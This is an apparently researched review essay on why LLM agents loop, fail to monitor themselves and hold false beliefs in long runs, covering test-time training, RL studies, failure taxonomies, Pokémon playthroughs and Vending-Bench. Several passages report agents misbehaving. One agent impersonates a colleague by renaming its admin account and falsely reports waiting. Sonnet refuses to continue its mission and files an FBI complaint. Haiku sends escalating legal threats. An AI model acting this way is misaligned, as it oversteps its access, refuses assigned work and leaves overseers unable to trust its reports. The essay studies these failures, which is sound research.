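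In one of these games, Qwen3.5-9B had to put two bars of soap in a garbage can. It picked up one bar, tried to take the other and was told that nothing had happened. Without training, it put the first bar down, picked up the second, put that down too, and continued like this until step 50 without ever visiting the garbage can. With aTTT, it took the same first eight steps, then carried the first bar to the garbage can and finished the task at step 14.

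This example provides little evidence about the treatment of repeated text. The agent trained every five steps and had done so only once before the two runs diverged. That first update gave every token full weight because there was no earlier training text to compare with. Either that ordinary update changed the agent's next move or the difference was chance.

### Training compared with reading

Progress notes may help a model more when it trains on them than when it reads them in its prompt. Qwen3.5-9B completed 54.3% of AlfWorld tasks when it trained on its notes, 49.3% when the scaffold put the notes in its prompt, and 50.7% with neither. A setting that discourages the model from reusing recent words did not help either, at 49.7%. The comparison between training and prompting supports the fixed-weights explanation fairly directly, at least for this model and this way of presenting the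 notes.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, found the reverse when the same model worked through series of related tasks, such as issues from one software project. They measured success on each task before the model had learned anything from it:

| What the model carried over from earlier attempts | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
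| Weights trained with rewards | 37.0% |
| Records of attempts in its context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The records showed how the model had solved similar tasks, whereas a progress note from an unfinished run usually contains no solution. A model can therefore learn effectively by reading, even if its weights never change, when the text contains something worth copying.

Reading records of earlier attempts also led agents on database tasks to increasingly submit answers without first running a test query. Adding weight updates based on rewards largely restored the test queries.

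### Repetition that training produces

Developers more often train agents before deployment, using reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *RAGEN* that this training can itself produce repetitive reasoning, which they named the Echo Trap.

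In the simplest task, a model chose between two options called Dragon and Phoenix. Phoenix always gave a reward of 0.15, while Dragon gave 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Before training, the model offered varied guesses about what the names implied. After 150 rounds, it wrote in nearly identical words each time that it would pick Dragon, without giving a reason. Dragon was the better choice on average, so the reward gave the model no incentive to keep its reasoning.

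The process feeds on itself. Training strengthens whatever wording accompanied a success, and the model then produces less varied attempts for the next round. One of the methods in *RAGEN* compares each attempt with others at the same task:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R_i is the reward for attempt i and A_i determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. If every attempt earns the same reward, no attempt stands out and there is nothing useful to learn from the comparison. In FrozenLake, with another training method, the spread of rewards fell sharply at round 40, and the average reward collapsed at round 90. Training only on the half of the task instances with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse.

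The repetition in the Dragon task appeared across separate attempts, so it is not the same as retrying a failed action within one run. *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), found that a model's reasoning could look varied each time it faced the same situation, yet hardly depend on which situation it was facing. This suggests a connection between the two kinds of repetition, because a model that reasons this way would struggle to respond to an error message. Entropy did not reveal the problem because it measures only the variety. Training on the task instances with the most varied rewards also helped here, raising one 3-billion-parameter model's success rate in a box-pushing puzzle from 12.9% to 28.9%.

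Training can also lengthen an agent's runs. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a coding agent with 4 billion parameters whose validation score rose from 29.7 to 33.3 during training. Over the same period, its average run grew from about 36 turns to 76, and the number of runs that a filter flagged as degenerate rose from 23 to 194. The flagged runs included those that passed 60 turns without earning any reward for correctness. The developers rejected this version despite its higher score.

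Training on a stuck run can also discourage the useful steps that came before the agent got stuck. Suppose an agent asks three useful questions, then repeats itself until it runs out of turns. Because the run fails, training may make the useful questions less likely along with the repeats. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, reduced this effect by cutting training runs short once progress stalled. In a task where agents had to identify hidden circuits, ending a run after three queries in a row had eliminated no candidates raised success from 61.7% to 77.8%. Giving each step a 10% chance of ending the run also raised success, to 69.0%, so part of the benefit may come simply from shorter runs.

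### Penalising repeated observations

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, changed the reward to discourage loops directly. During training, an agent lost one-fortieth of the reward for completing a task whenever an observation exactly matched an earlier one from the same run. AlfWorld gives the same "Nothing happens" reply to every invalid action, so every invalid action after the first in a run incurs the penalty, even if the agent has changed the wording. This catches small variations on a failed approach, which a check for identical actions would miss.

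To measure the effect, the researchers trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 rounds, with and without the penalty:

| Result in AlfWorld | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an observation | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Invalid actions after the first, per run | 9.87 | 4.65 |
| Tasks completed | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Tasks completed in unfamiliar rooms | 34.4% | 52.3% |

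These figures come from one training run per setting, so luck in training could explain some of the difference. But the improvement in unfamiliar rooms suggests the agent had learned more than the layout of the rooms it trained in. Its weights stayed fixed throughout these tests, so an agent can avoid looping without weight updates during a task if training beforehand has given it better habits.

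After 300 rounds, the agent completed 94.0% of AlfWorld tasks and 78.3% of WebShop tasks. In AlfWorld, 11.5% of its steps repeated an action or observation, compared with 45.3% for an agent trained by GiGPO, an existing reinforcement learning method. The difference was much smaller in WebShop, 40.8% against 43.3%. The gap was also smaller in a separate AlfWorld comparison with a retrained GiGPO agent, where 8.7% of the agent's steps repeated an observation, against 16.7% for GiGPO.

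The penalty needs careful tuning. It made training unstable when set to a tenth of the success reward, and made no difference at a hundredth. Like DeLoop's definition of a loop, it also makes no exception for long jobs where repeating a check is correct.

### Separating useful experience from repeated failure

Changing the weights is not enough to stop repetition, because training can strengthen a bad habit as easily as a good one. The training method also has to separate useful experience from repeated failure. aTTT uses novelty to do this, which is an imperfect guide. It gives full weight in training to a mistake described in new words, and less to a correct step that the agent has to repeat, such as opening one cupboard after another.

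A measured score is a better guide where one exists. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one problem at a time, with 50 rounds of 512 attempts, at a cost of about $500 per problem. One problem was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Each working attempt had a running time, so training could favour even slight improvements. The final program took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. An agent fixing a bug often has no such score partway through, and may learn only at the end whether its solution passed.

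Training a model with information about success does not always help. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the predictions it would make after seeing a successful attempt or feedback. The average success rate was 27.1%, slightly below the untrained model's 28.8%.

The choice of past attempts also mattered when the model only read them. Under one rule for filling the context, keeping only successful attempts raised the average success rate from 43.5% to 49.4%. But on the software issues, agents did better when the context also included failed attempts, so removing every failure can also remove useful information.

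## Whether agents notice that they are failing

An agent can learn from its own attempts only if it can tell progress from failure. Several research groups have looked for weak self-monitoring by reading failed runs and sorting them by the ability the agent seemed to lack.

### Sorting failures by the missing ability

In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks. The models ranged from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 Mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.5. The tasks included customer-service conversations and household tasks in AlfWorld.

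*TRACE* divides failures into three groups: action and plan, monitoring, and outcome evaluation. Suppose a customer asks an agent to move a flight to Tuesday. If the agent calls the wrong tool, that is an action and plan failure. If the tool returns a confirmation for Wednesday and the agent carries on, that is a monitoring failure. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight is on Tuesday, that is an outcome evaluation failure. *TRACE* also links each type of failure to skills such as tracking the current state, self-correction and following a policy.

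Some failure patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families, and the researchers attribute them to abilities the models lack. Recurrence across benchmarks makes it less likely that one badly designed environment produced them. But a single wrong date can lead to failures in all three groups, so the size of each group depends on which failures the readers choose to count.

It also depends on the list of labels. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes 115 failed runs in which people labelled by hand the first error that the run could not recover from. Its nine categories do not include monitoring. The agent that ignored the Wednesday confirmation would probably fall under "misinterpretation of tool output", which describes what the agent did without naming a missing ability.

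### Agents that diagnose computer faults

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, report on 310 runs in which agents investigated outages in computer systems. They tested three models, all using an agent built with Codex, and scored them by recall, the share of the correct findings that an agent's answer included.

| Model | Runs | Average recall | Kinds of failure per failed run | Runs that lost earlier history |
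|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

The label "incorrect verification" best predicted failure across all three models. It applies when an agent checks its work and wrongly approves it. Gemini often found the right signals but finished without confirming its conclusion, for example without checking that an alert had cleared. Sebin and colleagues report a 52% increase in this label in Gemini's failed runs compared with its successful ones, but they don't specify whether they mean percentage points.

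Kimi-K2 had more trouble deciding when to stop. In its failed runs, stopping too early increased by 46% and not recognising when to stop increased by 43%. Some runs ended just before the agent would have solved the problem, and others went on indefinitely. In about a quarter of its failed runs, it left the original task, often to debug its own investigation scripts after a minor tool error. In 92% of its failed runs, its actions did not match its reasoning. It frequently identified the correct next step and then ran a redundant or irrelevant command.

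In Berkeley's account of the study, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) conclude that agents often lose track of their overall state. That would explain why some stop too early and others continue after the task is done, because an agent that doesn't know how far it has got can't judge whether it has finished. The mismatch between reasoning and action suggests a further problem, since an agent that works out the right step but doesn't take it needs to act on its reasoning rather than monitor itself more closely.

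Repetition was a poor sign of failure in this kind of work, where repeated queries are often legitimate. Kimi-K2 repeated itself in more than 90% of its successful runs, and Gemini repeated itself less in failed runs than in successful ones.

In its runs, GPT-OSS-120B seemed to forget the alerts it was investigating. Sebin and colleagues label this loss of history and treat it as a flaw in the model. The scaffold could have caused some of these cases, because the label alone doesn't show whether the alerts were still in the model's context.

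Task difficulty may also have caused both the bad checks and the failures. *Failure as a Process* (2026) summarises a larger study by Mehtiyev and Assunção, which covered 9,374 runs by software agents. Longer runs failed more often overall, but they failed less often once the researchers controlled for task difficulty. Successful runs did more to gather context and validate results than failed ones, which supports the emphasis on checking.

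### How far to trust the labels

The IBM account doesn't specify whether people or a model labelled the 310 runs. The labels themselves come from MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed by reading more than 150 runs of systems in which several agents work together. They measured agreement between readers with Cohen's kappa:

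κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of decisions on which two readers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Three readers labelled five runs and agreed with a kappa of only 0.24. They rewrote the definitions together, then reached 0.92 on five new runs and 0.84 on five more. OpenAI's o1 agreed with the human readers at 0.77 with examples in its prompt and 0.58 without them. Each reader made only 70 yes-or-no decisions per round, one for each of 14 labels on each of five runs, and these readers had spent hours settling their disagreements. The high scores show that a practised team can apply the labels consistently, but a new team might not.

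Readers can agree that something failed and still disagree about the reason. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared its standard grader with native speakers of 11 languages on answers to reasoning questions. On whether an answer was wrong, kappa was 0.93. On whether wrong answers belonged to a particular category of reasoning failure, the two agreed 50.7% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 45.7%. That gives a kappa of

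(0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) ≈ 0.09.

Repetition seems especially hard to label. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. All three chose the same point of failure in 74% of cases. Of the four main categories, they agreed least about repeated or stalled progress (kappa = 0.37).

People who label failed runs can also blame an agent for something the scaffold did. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, in which one agent coordinates several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinator, which ended the coordinator's work. In 25 of those, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. People who labelled the same runs before this study had attributed 21 of the 25 failures to an agent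 other than the coordinator. Some of those agents may have made mistakes, but none of them had a chance to check the final answer.

### A query that ran 254 times

An incident at the company Funnel shows that a model's monitoring can be hard to separate from the design of its tools. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Catovic, 2026) describes a test in which the company randomly assigned each new task in its internal data agent to either GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, or Claude Opus 4.8.

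GLM responded more than twice as fast as Opus but took 14% longer to finish a task, partly because it averaged 19 tool calls to Opus's 11. It executed the same database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another, and every call succeeded. In one of these runs, GLM was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only a 20-row preview, so running the query again could only produce another preview.

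GLM never received an error message, so to notice the problem it had to compare the results, see that no new rows had appeared, and work out that the tool was limiting the output. A note such as "showing 20 of 3,000 rows", with instructions for getting the rest, would have made most of that reasoning unnecessary. Blocking duplicate queries would have reduced the number of queries run without providing the missing rows.

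Funnel's agent had other faults, including saved instructions that referred to database tables and fields that didn't exist. Opus handled most of these problems, which suggests that better monitoring can compensate for a badly designed tool. Catovic still puts much of the responsibility on the scaffold and recommends that tools distinguish previews from complete results.

Random assignment makes it fair to compare the models' average number of calls, although a few runs with hundreds of calls could have raised GLM's average considerably. To find out how much each fault contributed, Funnel would have had to test both models with the original tool and with a clearer one. If GLM stopped repeating the query with the clearer tool while Opus did equally well with both tools, the tool's design would matter mainly for models with weaker monitoring.

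### Correcting reasoning without outside feedback

Doubts about self-monitoring go back to experiments on single answers, where there are no tools to complicate the result. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. Without outside feedback, accuracy usually fell:

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
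|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Its accuracy rose to 84.3% when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when it should stop revising. The model could therefore fix some of its mistakes, but it couldn't reliably identify which answers were wrong.

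Later work investigated whether models fail to correct an error because they cannot or because they do not try. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The "blind spot" is the loss of accuracy when the error appears as the model's own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the model's error) / (accuracy with the user's error).

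A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when a planted error is presented as its own instead of the user's. If accuracy falls from 80% to 28%, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the errors but did not use it.

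Natural errors were much harder to fix than planted ones. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tests with planted errors therefore probably overstate how much a simple prompt would help in practice. In the running-total task, instructions to check earlier answers also gave little lasting benefit.

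Training data may explain the blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in collections of training examples. The typical example contained none in four ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. Training a model on 5,306 examples of errors being corrected reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Reasoning models recover from many planted errors without outside feedback. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes into models' reasoning. Qwen3-4B backtracked in its written reasoning and recovered in 42.7% of cases on school mathematics and 81.9% on a set of harder problems. DeepSeek-R1 models corrected fewer than 6% of the school mathematics errors in writing, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right answer even though the mistake remained in their written reasoning.

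These results limit the 2023 finding to the models and methods of its time. They also show that a model can correct an error without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so a reader who looks only for phrases such as "that was wrong" will miss some corrections.

Comparing models by the share of their own errors that they correct can also mislead. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper suggests that stronger models avoid the easy errors, so the ones they make are harder to fix.

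### Noticing a problem and acting on it

One objection to the self-monitoring explanation is that it may only restate the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

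That agent failed to monitor its progress, but this doesn't explain why it kept waiting. It may never have connected the names on the screen with the missing reply, or it may have suspected a problem but couldn't think of another way to reach Alex.

The link between incorrect verification and failure is partly circular for the same reason. An agent that checks a wrong answer and submits it gets the "incorrect verification" label because the answer was wrong. To avoid this, readers would have to judge each check without knowing how the run ended.

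The label "incorrect verification" also covers very different problems. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found incorrect verification in 44. The original fault in those runs was a wrong decision in 16, an invented fact in 16, a garbled handover between agents in 6, a misread result in 4 and a defective task description in 2. Checking sources more carefully would catch an invented fact, but it would not help an agent that had received a defective task description.

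Their detailed reading comes closer to distinguishing agents that miss evidence of an error from agents that notice it but don't act. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. In 41 of those runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but did not change course. Agents acted on it in only 7. Magentic-One's coordinator often detected its own loops and made a new plan, but the new plan typically changed the next action while keeping the belief that had caused the loop.

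Claude, a language model, assigned all these labels, and the researchers have not yet measured how well its labels agree with human ones. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. Because every run failed, the sample leaves out runs in which an agent noticed an error and fixed it.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined runs, including successful ones, by agents that used websites and desktop programs. It recorded 1,403 errors, and three people checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help. On tasks where all three models in the desktop tests made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. The difference between the two Claude models suggests that recovery has improved.

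When agents recovered, they usually recognised the error within about one step, but the time they took to correct it varied much more. These timings cover only errors that the agents eventually fixed, so they are weak evidence that correcting errors is harder than noticing them. The researchers also counted a targeted correction as a sign of recognition, so they would miss cases where an agent noticed an error but did nothing visible about it.

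Some recoveries resemble learning within a task. After recovering from an error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. They may have reused what had worked, which would contradict the strongest version of the fixed-weights explanation. But an agent that has fixed one error of a certain type may simply find that type easy to fix.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents running on newer models on business tasks such as issuing refunds. A broad category of tool-handling errors accounted for 97.0% of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts and 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's. These are shares of failures, so they don't mean that the models failed often. They also don't show how often agents noticed that they were failing, because the category includes both agents that continued as though a failed action had succeeded and agents that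 may well have noticed a tool error but could not recover from it.

An experiment could separate these cases by stopping a run just after a result has contradicted the agent's approach and making four copies of the history and environment:

1. The agent continues without any change.
2. Researchers ask the agent whether its approach is working and why. They then discard this copy, so that the question cannot affect the run.
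3. The agent receives a true statement of the problem, without a solution, and continues.
4. The agent receives the same statement and a workable next step.

If the unchanged copy usually fails, the other three would indicate why:

| Likely reason for the failure | Identifies the problem when asked | Recovers when told of the problem | Recovers when also given a next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot recognise the problem | No | Yes | Yes |
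| It can recognise the problem but doesn't check unprompted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It recognises the problem but has no solution | Yes | No | Yes |
| It cannot change course even with a solution | Yes | No | No |

Researchers would need to repeat each continuation several times to allow for chance. They would also have to ask the same question at points where nothing was wrong, because otherwise an agent that always reports a problem would seem good at noticing its failures. They could use a neutral note of similar length to test whether an interruption helps regardless of its content.

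Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. *BenchTrace* (2026) corresponds to the second copy, using 1,821 recorded situations to test whether models can detect, locate and diagnose a failure when asked. The agents in *Seeing Isn't Believing* fit the table's first row because they held wrong beliefs until they received a true description. Pakhomov and colleagues' agents fit the third row, where better monitoring alone would not make the run succeed, because they clearly improved only when told the correct value.

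## False beliefs in long runs: Pokémon and a simulated vending business

Agents act on false beliefs even in short puzzle games, but these beliefs can do more damage in a run that lasts thousands of steps. Researchers and hobbyists have recorded such runs in Pokémon games and a simulated vending business.

A false belief can last because the agent wrote it into its notes, goals or summaries, which the scaffold may show to the model again at every step. It can also last because the model keeps forming it again, from its training or from a misleading observation still in its context. Correcting the notes would remove a stored belief, but a belief that comes from training could return at the next step.

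### The scaffold behind Gemini's Pokémon runs

In the Pokémon role-playing games, the player walks between towns, catches creatures and trains them for battles. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes two complete playthroughs of Pokémon Blue by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Joel Zhang, a developer not affiliated with Google, built the scaffold and streamed the playthroughs. The first took 813 hours, during which he kept changing the scaffold, and the second took 406.5 hours with no changes.

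| Part of the scaffold | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| Game data | Text drawn from the game's memory, along with a screenshot |
| Map | Every square the agent had explored, with its type and a count of visits |
| History | Recent actions and older summaries. A summary replaced the actions every 100 turns, and the scaffold condensed the summaries every 1,000 turns |
| Goals | Three ranked goals, plus others such as contingency plans |
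| Critic | A second instance of Gemini that reviewed the play every 25 turns and tried to point out false statements |
| Planners | Two more instances of Gemini, one for finding routes and one for puzzles with boulders |

Gemini had trouble reading the screen, so it relied mostly on the text. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, the agent played about as well as before. The finished games therefore show what the model could do with an accurate map and regular criticism, but they provide little evidence of whether it could have kept track of its position alone.

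### The search for the tea

At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In FireRed and LeafGreen, later remakes of the game, the guard wants an item called tea, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. Gemini seems to have learned about the remakes in training. Several times it decided it needed the tea, and it spent many hours looking for the item or trying to give it to the guard. It must eventually have handed over a drink, because it finished the game.

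For the second game, the prompt told Gemini to act as a player completely new to Pokémon and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. According to *Gemini 2.5*, this worked at least in part, and the agent avoided several false beliefs from other games. The instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge at a few critical points. The second game also used a newer version of the model and a finished scaffold, so its shorter playing time doesn't measure the prompt's effect.

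The tea belief came from the model's training, so deleting it from the notes probably would not have been enough. The new prompt addressed the model's reliance on what it had learned in training. But stored goals may well have prolonged each search, because Gemini's scaffold kept showing them to the model.

*Gemini 2.5* uses the term "context poisoning" for false statements about the game that spread through the agent's goals and summaries and can take a very long time to undo. In one example, the agent planned to enter and leave a house in the hope that a guard would move. If it had recorded at turn 60 that this makes the guard move, the summary at turn 100 could keep that claim but drop the moves that had failed to support it. The agent would have no record to check the claim against.

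The critic offered limited protection because it received the same context as the agent. It could detect a contradiction in that text but could not recover an observation that a summary had left out. *Gemini 2.5* names the critic, along with the goals, as a cause of the agent's fixations. Poisoned notes also led the agent to deliberately let all its creatures faint instead of trying to walk out. Fainting returns the player to the nearest healing centre and costs half the player's money.

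### Repetition in the same games

Once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Zhang's agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. This resembles the copying that Gumaan measured in much smaller models. But *Gemini 2.5* describes the observation as anecdotal, and the longest histories may have coincided with harder parts of the game.

In one maze, some floor tiles send the player sliding. An item and the correct staircase look close by to the south, but the player can reach them only by a long detour. The main agent repeatedly struggled with puzzles like this. The route planner, which was the same model with a different prompt, solved this one on its first attempt when it had to plan the whole route at once. Since Gemini could solve the maze, the main agent's long history may have interfered, or the agent may have lacked the planner's instruction to check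 the route against the map.

The agent could also abandon methods that had failed. On a sloping road, it became trapped on a square that a player can leave only by pressing buttons faster than the scaffold allowed. It tried walking, digging and using an escape rope, but the game blocked all three. After four hours, it flew to another town on a Pokémon it had earlier taught to fly. The scaffold created this trap, which can't occur in the ordinary game, so Gemini could not have remembered the solution from a guide. The agent found a new approach within the run, though slowly, without any change to its weights.

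### Later Pokémon runs

Newer models finish the games much faster. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5 needed 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier o3. TweakTown's *ChatGPT-5 just beat Pokémon Red in record time for an AI* attributes the improvement to fewer hallucinations and to better planning and spatial skills. The step counts can't confirm this explanation, because each of these changes would shorten a game. They also can't be compared with Gemini's, because developers count steps differently.

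Differences between scaffolds make such comparisons even harder. The anonymous *Research Notes* tested Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, starting from a basic scaffold by David Hershey of Anthropic, and concluded that success depends heavily on the scaffold and its tools.

In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed with a vision-only scaffold. That is a large advance on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which needed the game's data as text. But "vision-only" describes how the model perceived the game and doesn't specify what notes or summaries it could keep. FireRed is also one of the games in which the guard does want tea, so the memory that misled Gemini would have helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

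The blogger qingze read Claude Fable 5's reasoning during another vision-only game of FireRed and saw how much a model can draw on such memories. The agent won its first badge after 1,785 turns. It had written down the details of one errand 141 turns before the game gave it the parcel, including which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect. Later it recognised an opponent by a famous line of dialogue and tried to recall his team, which was not on the screen.

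In a game of Pokémon Sapphire, the same model's notebook identified the game as Pokémon Ruby from start to finish. qingze reports that the agent never checked the screen to find out which version it was playing. The villains are Team Magma in Ruby and Team Aqua in Sapphire, and the agent hedged by writing "Team Aqua/Magma", so it seems not to have been fully sure of the version. The wrong title probably survived because the agent kept the note without checking it, not because it concluded again at every step that the game was Ruby.

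The mistake also seems to have done little harm. The agent won its first badge nearly 700 turns earlier than it had in FireRed, which qingze attributes mainly to two changes in the scaffold. The agent had to do mostly the same things in both versions, so its plans rarely depended on which one it was playing.

In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze ran a further test using a fan-made game from January 2026. The game is essentially absent from Claude's training data, which removes the advantage of a memorised guide. The player starts as a member of the criminal Team Rocket, in a building that serves as an enemy hideout in FireRed. Because the places are familiar but their roles have changed, the game can also show whether an agent trusts its memory of FireRed over what is on the screen.

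### A business with a $2 daily fee

A vending business has simpler rules than Pokémon and gives an agent less to remember from training. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had each agent run one simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The agent found wholesalers through a search engine and ordered by email, and another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies. Goods arrived in storage a few days later. The agent then had to tell a sub-agent, which stood in for an on-site worker, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash.

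Sales depended on price, weather, season, the day of the week and the variety of products. A run lasted for up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was its final net worth:

net worth = cash in hand + cash left in the machine + unsold stock at wholesale prices.

An agent that did nothing would lose only $2 a day, so a score a little under $500 usually means the agent sold almost nothing. The researchers planned five runs for each model. One person with no experience of the task also played for five hours.

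| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped (average) | Day memory filled (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67, the end of the run | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
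| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Sonnet beat the human on average, but only three of its five runs made money. It sold nothing in its worst run. In its best, it tracked stock and daily sales and found that it sold more at weekends.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

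Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and went wrong because of a mistake about a delivery. Each order was followed by an email with an expected arrival date. Agents typically assumed on the morning of that date that the goods were already in storage, but they could arrive later in the day. Sonnet made this mistake and told the sub-agent to fill the machine, and the sub-agent reported errors because there was nothing to put in it. Sonnet could have solved the problem by waiting for the email that confirmed delivery or by checking the storage again later.

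Sonnet also wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without a sale. It would actually fail after ten days of unpaid fees, which Sonnet had more than enough money to pay. As the imagined deadline approached, it searched for a way to reach the company's executives and emailed them about a critical system failure. At message 245 it announced that it was closing the business.

The simulation had not closed the business, so it kept charging the daily fee. Sonnet treated the charge as theft rather than as evidence that the business was still open. At message 359, it addressed a report of "ongoing cyber financial crime" to the FBI. The scaffold kept sending a standard reminder to continue the mission, and Sonnet refused, insisting that the business no longer existed. By its own count, it had lost $24 and had $476 left, which matches Sonnet's lowest score. The run ended at message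 1,076, which was empty.

At each step, Sonnet saw the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, which came to include its own announcements that the business was dead. The false belief persisted there much as the wrong count did in Serval's ledger. Stored notes do not explain the collapse, because the scaffold gave agents several places to keep notes but showed them only on request, and Backlund and Petersson found that Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never retrieved them.

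Claude 3.5 Haiku ended up in a similar position after checking its storage once, before the goods arrived. It concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day, shortening the notice in its threats of legal action from 30 days to one second. The goods had arrived, and a second check of the storage would have shown this. Each email was different, but all relied on that one early check. By the time Haiku was complaining of 77 days of fees, the check had probably dropped out of its visible history, while its recent accusations remained.

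Other agents drew different conclusions from the same kind of delay. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent later began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and did so for about 1,300 messages.

Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did in one run. It declared its business a failure at message 245 and stopped doing useful work. Hundreds of messages later, it began writing about itself as a character in a story, and the character checked its inbox. At message 1,081, the agent noticed the date on a delivery email it had already seen and worked out for the first time that the goods had arrived after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It then had the sub-agent fill the machine and made some sales.

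### Whether collapses came when memory was full

To test whether long histories explained the collapses, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's sales stopped with the average day its 30,000-token history filled up. The correlation across the nine models was only 0.167, and they concluded that the failures did not seem to stem from memory limits.

The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion because it depends on a single model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are also identical, which suggests that its figures come from only one run. But a high correlation would not prove that memory caused the failures, because an agent that does little each day takes more days to fill its history and may also take more days to fail.

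On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its history was full, and Haiku stopped 24 days before its own was. The text stops growing once the history is full, so its increasing length can't be the only cause. Old messages also begin to disappear at that point, and seven of the nine models stopped selling after it on average, so lost messages may have contributed to some collapses. Lost messages are a poor explanation for the misread deliveries, because those orders were only a few days old.

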